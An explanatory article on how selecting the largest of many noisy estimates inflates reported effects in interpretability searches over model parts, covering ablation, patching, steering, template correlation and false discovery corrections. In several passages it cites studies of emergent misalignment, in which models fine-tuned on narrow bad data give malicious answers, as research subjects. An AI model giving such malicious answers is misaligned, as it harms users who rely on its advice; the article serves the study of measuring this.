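# Shrinking effect sizes and the winner's curse in searches over many model features

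## Searching a model for the parts behind a behaviour

The winner's curse is the tendency of a measurement to be too high when someone chose it for being high. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the lot's value. The same bias arises when researchers measure many candidates with some error and report the largest result. It has recently become a concern in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks behave by examining what their internal parts do.

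A typical study in this field starts from one behaviour of a language model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or giving malicious advice. The researchers search hundreds, thousands or millions of the model's parts for the few that drive the behaviour, then publish how much the behaviour changes when they alter those parts. The change tends to be smaller when someone measures it again.

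### Heads, neurons and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn adds to the numbers in this list, and the final list determines a score for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

Half of each layer consists of attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use to try out most of their methods, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Mistral-7B has 1,024. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched Mistral-7B for places where the internal arrangement of demographic groups matches how those groups answer opinion surveys. The search covered 1,089 candidate locations,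 made up of the heads, the residual stream and the output of each layer's other half. Robbani names the winner's curse as the hazard of picking the best one.

The other half of a layer is a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose hidden units are called neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 460,000. Many researchers gave up on explaining models in terms of neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think this was premature. They found that 100 to 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

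The usual alternative is to look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. To find such directions they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th entry, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that entry is on the current input. For nearly all entries, $f_i(x)$ is zero. Each entry is called a latent. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for the concept that the model supposedly represents. The distinction matters because the two may not match.

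Dictionaries are much bigger than the layers they describe. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models with about 16,000 to a million latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that a search could turn up.

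### Three ways to intervene

A part of a model can be active during a behaviour without causing it. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a model is asked for the colour of grass and answers "Green", and two features that both seem to be about green are active. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect because that feature has to do with green as a numerical colour code. Suppressing it does change the answer to a question about the code for green. The two features were most active on similar-looking text, but their connections to later features differed, with one leading mostly to colour codes and the other to the naming of colours. Across ten groups of similar-looking features, however, knowing the connections only modestly helped a language model guess which feature would change the answer, so intervening on the features remains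 the direct test.

Researchers mostly use three kinds of intervention. Zero ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, and mean ablation removes it by substituting its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the contribution the same part made in another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate patching with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre run, overwrites one part of the Colosseum run with them, and checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Anything the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about a landmark, stays fixed.

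Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a feature's direction from the model's activations to see whether the behaviour gets stronger or weaker. Using a closely related method, Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

### One search, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues searched the attention heads of GPT-2 small for the ones behind a small grammatical skill.

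1. They chose a behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the person who is not the giver.
2. They chose a score, the logit difference. A logit is the raw score of a token before the model converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.
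3. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.
4. They intervened on every head in turn. On each prompt they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with what the same head produced when three unrelated names stood in the sentence.
5. They averaged the change in the logit difference over many prompts, which gave one number per head.
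6. They looked for the largest numbers. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect: patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it.

The team called the three heads "name mover heads" and worked backwards from them to a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the task. This is a localisation claim, which attributes a behaviour to a small, named set of parts.

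The choice of score can greatly change the measured success rate. When scored by logit difference, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used the same type of sentence but counted a success only when the first word the model wrote was the right name. By that measure, it succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts.

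A team can intervene on each of 144 heads but not on each of millions of latents, so most searches over latents begin with a ranking that takes less compute. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched an SAE's 2.1 million latents for those behind emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They measured misalignment as the share of malicious answers to 44 test prompts, as graded by GPT-4o. Steering with every latent on every prompt would have taken some 92 million runs, so they ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen after the bad training and kept the top 1,000. They steered with each of these at a fixed strength, took the ones that produced the most misalignment, and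 ended up with ten after adjusting the strength for each latent.

A ranking that takes little compute can put a latent first even if it doesn't cause the behaviour. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the activity of 24,576 latents on prompts where GPT-2 small failed with their activity on prompts where it succeeded. The top-ranked latent, labelled "cryptographic keys", was active almost only on sentences in which somebody hands over "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences. Ablating the latent on the 45 sentences reduced the number of correct answers from three to two, so it was not causing the failures, at least at that layer.

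Anything a search could have reported is a candidate, whether it is a latent, a head, a layer or a setting. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B that drew on dictionaries of 131,000 latents at three layers. The steering strength is whichever value yields the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers are incoherent, so an effect measured at that strength is already the largest of several for the same latent.

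### Effect sizes and their errors

The effect size of an intervention is how much the behaviour changes, in stated units such as percentage points for a rate or logits for a logit difference. Some studies instead divide by the spread of the data. The "keys" latent had a Cohen's $d$ of 2.93, meaning its average activity on failed prompts and on successful prompts differed by 2.93 standard deviations.

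Behind every reported effect stands one that nobody can observe directly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the true effect of a part as its average effect over all the prompts that belong to the behaviour. Researchers can run only a finite set of them, and the average over that set is the estimate:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[S(x)], \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(x_j)$$

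where $S(x)$ is the change in the score on prompt $x$ and $n$ the number of prompts.

Take an invented example. A team steers a model with one feature on 100 prompts, sampling several answers to each. Without steering, 12% of the answers are harmful; with steering, 21% are. The estimate is 9 percentage points. The change differs from prompt to prompt, though. On some it is 80 points, on most it is close to nothing, on a few it is negative, and the standard deviation $s$ of the 100 changes is 40 points. The standard error says how far the estimate would typically stray from the true effect if the team repeated the experiment with fresh prompts:

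$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{100}} = 4 \text{ points}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 1 to 17 points. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. The estimate of 9 points is 2.25 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the effect is statistically significant, though the data fit a tiny effect nearly as well as a very large one.

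Méloux and colleagues measured how much effects vary between prompts for the edges of GPT-2 small, the connections between its parts. When they computed each effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, so 100 prompts would leave a standard error of only about 5% of the effect. But exact computation is slow, and most searches over edges use a fast approximation based on gradients. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so 100 prompts would leave a standard error of more than 10%. Rates of rare behaviours in sampled answers, as in the invented example, can be noisier still.

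### Where the noise comes from

The noise in these searches comes from outside the forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. As Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the forward pass itself is deterministic, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always produce the same result.

The most obvious source of noise is the choice of prompts, since another equally good set would have given a different average. It is the only source in the GPT-2 search above, where the score came directly from the logits. Wording alone can change scores substantially. Robbani scored each location in Mistral-7B by the correlation between the model's arrangement of groups and the survey's. For groups defined by race and religion, the best score in the residual stream was 0.07 with one phrasing of the prompt and 0.27 after averaging over four.

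Sampled answers add a second layer of chance, because a model that writes text usually draws each token at random from its probabilities and so answers the same prompt differently on different occasions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

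where $A$ is the score, $x$ the prompt and $\epsilon$ the randomness in answering it. The first term reflects differences between prompts, and only more prompts reduce its share of the error. The second reflects differences between answers to one prompt, and a team can average it away by sampling more answers.

Wang uses HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, as an example. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 points, and a difference between two such models must reach 11 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to 2 to 4. Steered and unsteered models can be compared in the same way, so a steering experiment that uses these methods can be far more precise than one that uses the same prompts without them.

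The OpenAI team then graded the answers using a language model with a written rubric and a cut-off score. For each model they called misaligned, they read a sample of the high-scoring answers to check that most had been graded correctly. A language model or a person may grade a borderline answer differently the second time. A different rubric would also change the scores, and the team's rubric was stricter than the one in the study that introduced the 44 prompts.

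The standard error and the p-value in the invented example were calculated as if the team had chosen its feature before seeing any data. In a search, the team chooses the feature after seeing the results. Heimersheim and Nanda call such searches exploratory, to distinguish them from experiments that test an existing hypothesis. Suppose the team had steered with 1,000 features, each estimate had a standard error of 4 points, and this feature had the largest effect, moving the behaviour by 9 points. If the team had named the feature in advance, 9 points would be a fair guess for its effect on new prompts, but for the winner of a search that guess is usually too high, because part of what put the feature on top was luck.

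## Why the largest of many estimates is too large

The share of a winning estimate that is due to luck depends on how noisy the estimates are, how much the true effects vary, and how many candidates the team compared. Thaler (1988) traces the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three Atlantic Richfield engineers who described it in 1971 in auctions of offshore oil leases.

The term "winner's curse" covers two gaps. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes them for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best one. The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimated effect minus its true effect. The global winner's curse is the winner's estimated effect minus the true effect of the best candidate, which may not be the one that won. Suppose a feature is reported to raise the rate of harmful answers by 9 points. A reader who wants to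 know what it will do on new prompts needs the selective version.

Regression to the mean is an older and more general idea, which Francis Galton described in 1886. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) illustrates it with simulated blood pressure readings. The patients' true pressures average 141 with a standard deviation of 13.6, and each reading adds an error with a standard deviation of 9.1. True differences between patients therefore make up 69% of the variance in the readings. A patient whose reading is 30 above average will be only about 21 above average at the next reading, because part of the first reading was error that is unlikely to recur. For the same reason, a patient whose reading is 30 below average will be only about 21 below at the next.

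The winner's curse is the bias in a single reported number that was chosen for its size, and it exists even if nobody measures again. If someone does, the decline they see is regression to the mean, which is a relation between two measurements. Regression to the mean also applies to low measurements, which tend to be followed by higher ones.

### When nothing has an effect

Suppose that none of the $K$ features in a search has any effect. Each estimate is then noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The estimates are right on average, but the largest is almost certainly above zero. With only three features, the largest already averages $0.85s$. The example comes from the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, who are quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, their name for this bias.

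A short calculation gives the pattern for larger searches. The chance that one estimate exceeds $x$ standard errors falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$, so among $K$ estimates about $K e^{-x^2/2}$ should lie beyond $x$. The largest estimate will be somewhere near the point where this number drops to one:

$$K e^{-x^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \sqrt{2 \ln K}$$

The largest of $K$ noisy estimates therefore grows very slowly with $K$, roughly as $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$. This formula is somewhat too high. In units of $s$, it gives 3.0 for 100 candidates, 3.7 for 1,000 and 4.3 for 10,000, while the exact averages are 2.5, 3.2 and 3.9. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it as an approximation unless $K$ is "fantastically large". They instead recommend the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $0.56/K$,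 which is nearly exact for 10,000 candidates. With either formula, going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the largest piece of noise by only about half.

In the invented steering experiment, the team tested 1,000 features, each with a standard error of 4 points, and the largest estimated effect was 9 points. If the errors were independent, the largest estimate from 1,000 features with no effect would be about 13 points on average.

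The errors would probably not be independent, though. A team usually tests all its features on the same prompts and compares them with the same unsteered answers. If the unsteered model gave unusually few harmful answers by chance, every feature would look stronger by the same amount. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. The shared part doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, and it averages out to zero over fresh sets of prompts, so only the specific part contributes to the winner's curse. In their experiments, which compared different instructions for a language model, the specific part was about half of the error variance. With the same split, the largest estimate among the 1,000 useless features would average about 9 points, which matches what the team found.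 That effect would then be no evidence that any of the 1,000 features works, even if it would be statistically significant for a feature chosen in advance.

### When true effects vary

Most searches probably include some candidates with real effects. The simplest model that allows for them has two layers, both normal:

$$\mu_i \sim N(0, t^2), \qquad \hat{\mu}_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, s^2)$$

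Here $\mu_i$ is the true effect of candidate $i$, $\hat{\mu}_i$ is its estimate, $t$ is the spread of the true effects, and $s$ is the noise. The estimates vary more than the true effects do, with a variance of $t^2 + s^2$, of which only $t^2$ is real. The best guess of a candidate's true effect keeps just that share of the estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid \hat{\mu}_i] = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,\hat{\mu}_i$$

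The fraction is the same quantity as the 69% in the blood pressure example, which Fontanari and Santos call repeatability. It multiplies the estimate of every candidate in the search, including those in the middle of the ranking. The winner loses the most points because its estimate is the largest.

The winner's estimate averages $e_K\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Multiplying this average by the fraction gives the winner's average true effect, which is also the average result we should expect from a replication on fresh prompts.

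Suppose the true effects of 10,000 features have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$ points, so the largest estimate is about $3.85 \times 2.24 \approx 8.6$ points. Only $1/(1+4)$, or 20%, of that should replicate, which is about 1.7 points. With 16 times as many independent prompts, the noise falls from 2 points to 0.5. The largest estimate is then only about 4.3 points, but the effect should replicate at about 3.4.

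| Candidates | Noise (points) | Winner's estimate | Winner's true effect | Overstatement | Share that replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 80% |

Under this model, the proportional loss depends on the noise relative to the spread of true effects, not on the number of candidates. The winner loses 80% of its estimated size whether the search covers 100 features or a million. The overstatement in points grows from 4.5 to 8.7, but the winner's true effect grows too, so a wider search still finds better features. This assumes that the extra candidates are as promising as the first ones. If a team adds features that hardly affect the behaviour, $t$ falls and the proportional loss gets worse.

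Comparing published effects can also be misleading. In the rows for 10,000 candidates, the careful team reports an effect half as large as the careless team's, even though its feature's true effect is twice as large. The best of the 10,000 features has a true effect of about 3.9 points on average. The careless team's choice falls short of this by 2.1 points and the careful team's by 0.4. Berman and colleagues call this shortfall regret, and it equals the selective winner's curse minus the global one.

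Hu and Tang tested the normal model on language models that try to improve themselves. Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions at a time, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 held-out questions. When the small set had 16 questions, the winner's lead over its group's average on the held-out questions was only 1% to 51% of its lead on the small set, depending on the Qwen model and task. Even a search over four candidates can therefore exaggerate the winner's lead badly. The normal model predicted the remaining share of the lead with an average error of about 6 percentage points. Using the actual distribution of effects, which had a long tail of disastrous rewrites, reduced the error to about 3 points.

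Using more questions reduced the overstatement about as much as the model predicts. In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the questions used to select them than on held-out questions when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. The model explains only part of that gap, because the runs reused the same questions for many rounds of selection. For the versions accepted in the first round, before any reuse, the average overstatement with 16 questions was 9.1 points, compared with a prediction of 9.0. Results for individual tasks differed from the prediction by several points in either direction.

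### A few large effects among many zeros

Under the normal model, true effects vary smoothly, with a few somewhat larger than the rest. Some behaviours may instead depend on only a few parts of the model. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 features each have a true effect of 20 points, the others have none, and the noise is again 2 points. The largest estimate among the features with no effect will be about 7.7 points, far below the estimates for the ten that matter. The largest estimate overall will be about 23 points, because it belongs to the luckiest of the ten, and that feature will replicate at 20. A team that reports all ten will overstate their average effect by almost nothing, because luck played no role in selecting them.

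The normal formula fails badly here because the ten real effects give the whole population a variance of only 0.4, so it would predict that the winning estimate of 23 points will replicate at about 2. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error in analysing product tests at Meta by using a heavy-tailed distribution of true effects, which allows for rare but very large effects. Under this distribution, the expected overstatement approaches zero as the estimate becomes more extreme, whereas under the normal model it grows in proportion to the estimate.

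The winners are reliable in this case because the real effects are well above the largest noise. If the ten features had true effects of 5 points, the highest estimate among them would be about 8.1 points, and the highest among the useless features about 7.7. The winner would be a real feature only slightly more often than not, and its estimate would still be at least 3 points too high. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, likewise report that the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options lie further apart. In simulations by Berman and colleagues with two versions of a product, the uncorrected estimate was the best choice when the difference between the versions was large (0.8 standard deviations), but not when it was small or absent.

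The spread of the estimates suggests which case applies. In the search of GPT-2 small's attention heads, only a few had a large effect, so the winner's curse was probably a minor problem there. When the top features are the end of a smooth tail of estimates, the normal model is safer to use and a large decline is more likely.

### Apparent losses in SkillsBench

A reanalysis of a benchmark for coding agents shows how large the bias can be when each estimate comes from very few runs. SkillsBench measures whether "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, help it complete tasks. On average they help a lot, but on some tasks agents did worse with the skill than without it. Other researchers had begun to use such results to decide which skills to drop. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) asked whether those losses were real.

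The unit is a cell, which is one task paired with one configuration (a particular model in a particular agent program). Each cell has at most three runs with the skill and three without, and nearly all runs score either 0 or 1. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill. About a third of the time, all three runs without the skill will pass, and then one failure in three runs with the skill will look like a loss of 33 points.

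To separate luck from real losses, Zhang and Long took the 1,202 cells with at least two runs in each condition and held out one run from each condition. They used the remaining runs to select the cells with an apparent loss, about 123 of them, and then checked those cells on the held-out runs. Across 2,000 random splits, the selected cells averaged −56.2 points on the runs used to select them and −9.9 on the held-out runs. With one or two selecting runs per condition, each a pass or a fail, the smallest possible loss is 50 points, so the average loss on those runs had to be at least that large.

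If all of the apparent losses had been noise, the held-out runs would have averaged about zero. The 95% confidence interval for their average is −16.8 to −2.7, so some of the loss carried over. By contrast, cells that Zhang and Long picked for a high score without the skill averaged −16.1 points on the runs used to select them but −0.5 on the held-out runs, with an interval that includes zero. That apparent loss came almost entirely from lucky scores in the runs without the skill.

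The selected cells are a mixture, with 26% of the held-out pairs showing a loss and 18% showing a gain, so the ratio 9.9/56.2, or 18%, should not be read as the real share of each apparent loss. A few skills may do serious harm in some cells and none in the rest. A technical fault, such as a failing server, could also have spoiled several runs in one condition, including the held-out run, without the skill being to blame. Zhang and Long could not tell these explanations apart. They also could not identify a harmful skill with confidence, because none of the 17 tasks with a negative average had a statistically significant loss. Their test would have missed moderate harm, since by their rough calculation three runs per condition can reliably detect only a loss of more than about 24 points on a task.

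### Many prompts from few templates

Interpretability researchers can sometimes largely avoid this problem by using more prompts. A psychologist has to recruit more people to reduce the noise, but a language model can run on another thousand sentences in minutes. For exactly computed effects in GPT-2 small, 100 prompts often left an error of only about 5% of the effect, and with so little noise, selecting the largest estimate inflates it only slightly.

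Compute is one limit on large searches, because every extra prompt requires a run for each candidate, and halving the noise takes four times as many prompts. Even with only 44 prompts, steering with every latent would have taken too much compute for OpenAI's team.

A more basic limit is that the prompts in such experiments are seldom independent. Researchers often make them by filling a few sentence templates with different names, as in the GPT-2 small search. An effect may be strong with one template and weak with another for reasons that have nothing to do with the names. If a team uses $m$ templates and fills each in $n$ ways, the variance of the average effect is

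$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between templates and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between prompts from the same template. More prompts per template reduce only the second term. The first stays the same until the team writes more templates.

Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that lies between templates, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. The number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is then

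$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this standard formula from survey statistics to safety tests whose prompts come from a few families of paraphrases. The result never exceeds $m/\rho$, however large $n$ becomes. With 400 prompts from 4 templates, it is about 92 if $\rho$ is 0.034, 5.4 if $\rho$ is 0.74, and 4.4 if $\rho$ is 0.9.

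All three values of $\rho$ come from real tests of language models. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found 0.74 for school mathematics problems that share a template but differ in their details. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, a 95% confidence interval that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only about half the time. The value near 0.9 comes from *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The whole set was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, and allowing for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

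The low value, 0.034, is Qiu's median for programming tasks from the same software project, so grouping does not always matter much. It is unclear which value is typical of interventions on a model's parts, because these tests measured whether answers were right. An intervention study measures the change on each prompt, which cancels out some of the differences in difficulty between templates. There is still reason to expect the wording to matter, as it did for Robbani's scores in Mistral-7B.

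Suppose the team in the worked example got its noise of 2 points from 100 prompts, 10 from each of 10 templates, and that $\rho$ is 0.74. If it now uses 16 times as many prompts but keeps the same 10 templates, the noise falls only to 1.97 points, not to 0.5. The winner's measured effect is 8.5 points instead of 8.6, and it should still replicate at only about 1.7 on new templates. The team may not notice the problem if it checks the winner on new prompts made from the old templates, because the luck from the choice of templates will recur.

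Repeated grades have the same limitation. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by a language model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Some interpretability researchers already count their data this way. To test whether one location in Mistral-7B affects survey answers, Robbani patched activations between 12 pairs of personas on 20 questions each. This gave 240 results, but the 20 from each pair depend on the same two personas, so Robbani calculated the p-values as if there were only 12. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

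## Chance findings when thousands of features are tested

Researchers who search over many features can report a feature that has no effect, which is a false discovery, or overstate the effect of a feature that works. The standard corrections for large searches deal only with false discoveries, so a team can apply them perfectly and still publish estimates much larger than the true effects.

### False discoveries

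In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained SAEs on RFdiffusion3, a model that designs proteins, and looked for latents that respond differently to toxins and other hazardous proteins than to harmless ones. Each SAE had 12,288 latents. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test flags about 5% of the latents that have no connection with hazard. Even if no latent had such a connection, testing all the latents in one SAE would therefore produce about $0.05 \times 12{,}288 \approx 614$ apparent hits.

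That number is an average. If the latents' errors were independent, nearly every such search would give between 565 and 665 hits. But latents that respond to the same chance patterns in the data cross the threshold together, so one search might give a hundred hits and another two thousand.

A well-known demonstration of the problem comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up the image, for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. At a threshold of 0.001, chance alone should produce about eight hits. They found 16, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. After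 they corrected for the number of tests, none remained, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%. In a journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues reported that the share of 2008 brain-imaging studies that had made such a correction ranged from 60% to 75% across the five journals they checked.

One kind of correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one false discovery in the whole search. With $K$ independent tests at 0.05 and no real effects, this probability is $1 - 0.95^K$, or 40% for 10 tests and 99.4% for 100. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

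$$P(\text{any false discovery}) \le K \times \frac{\alpha}{K} = \alpha$$

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are correlated. For 12,288 latents, it lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.000004, so an estimate must lie at least 4.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In the invented steering experiment, with 1,000 features and a standard error of 4 points, an estimated effect would have to reach 16 points, but the winning feature's was 9.

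A team that plans to follow up a hundred features may not mind if five of them are false. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) therefore proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported discoveries that are false.

1. Choose the share $q$ to tolerate and sort the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank $i$ with $iq/K$.
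3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than this limit. Report that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value.

Here are ten invented p-values with $q = 0.05$, so that the limit rises by 0.005 at each rank:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
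| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | no | no |

With this procedure, the team reports five features. They would have reported six without any correction and only two with Bonferroni. The feature at rank 3 has a p-value above its limit but still counts, because a feature further down the list has a p-value within its limit.

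The limits come from estimating the share of reported features that are false discoveries. If a team reports every feature with a p-value up to $t$, the features with no effect contribute at most about $Kt$ false discoveries. If it reports $R$ features in all, the false share is about $Kt/R$, and keeping this at or below $q$ requires $t \le Rq/K$. In the table, $t$ is 0.024 and $R$ is 5, so the false share is about $0.24/5$, or 4.8%.

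Benjamini and Hochberg point out that when no feature in the search has an effect, every discovery is false and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. A 5% limit then means at least 95% of such searches report nothing. In other cases the FDR is lower than the family-wise rate, so the procedure finds more. But the FDR is an average over many searches, and any one list can contain a much larger share of false discoveries. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive correlation.

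Yu and Olson used this procedure with $q = 0.05$. About 70 latents survived at an early block of the protein model and about 340 at a later one. If the p-values are right, about 17 of the 340 should be false on average. But the p-values are right only if the proteins are independent, and many proteins share ancestry. When Yu and Olson tested a classifier on proteins unrelated to those it had learned from, its score fell from 0.877 to 0.817, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The tests also measure only differences in the latents' activity, not their effect on the model's designs. In preliminary steering experiments, changing the activations had no effect on how hazardous a separate classifier rated the designs.

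### Stricter thresholds and exaggerated effects

Suppose a feature raises the rate of harmful answers by 12 points and the standard error is 4 points, so the true effect is 3 standard errors. Over repeated experiments, 85% of the estimates would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and these would average 13.1 points, 1.09 times the true effect.

Suppose the feature was one of 10,000 candidates and the team applies a Bonferroni correction. The threshold is then 4.56 standard errors, or 18.3 points. Only 6% of the estimates would pass, and each of these would be at least 50% too high because nothing below 18.3 points can pass. They would average 20 points, 1.66 times the true effect. A one-sided test lowers the threshold to about 4.4 standard errors and the average passing estimate to about 1.6 times the true effect.

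Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this number the exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, where M stands for magnitude:

$$\text{exaggeration ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat{\mu}| \;\big|\; \hat{\mu} \text{ is significant}\big]}{|\mu|} \approx 1 + \frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\varphi(c-\delta)}{1-\Phi(c-\delta)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true effect in standard errors, $c$ is the threshold, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The approximation leaves out significant estimates with the wrong sign, which are rare unless the effect is very small.

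| True effect (standard errors) | Share passing 1.96 | Exaggeration ratio | Share passing 4.56 | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.02% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 52% | 1.39 | 0.5% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 85% | 1.09 | 6% | 1.66 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 67% | 1.11 |
| 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 99% | 1.00 |

Reducing noise works much better than changing the threshold. With four times as many independent prompts, the same 12-point effect would be 6 standard errors from zero. It would pass the Bonferroni threshold 92% of the time, with an exaggeration ratio of 1.03.

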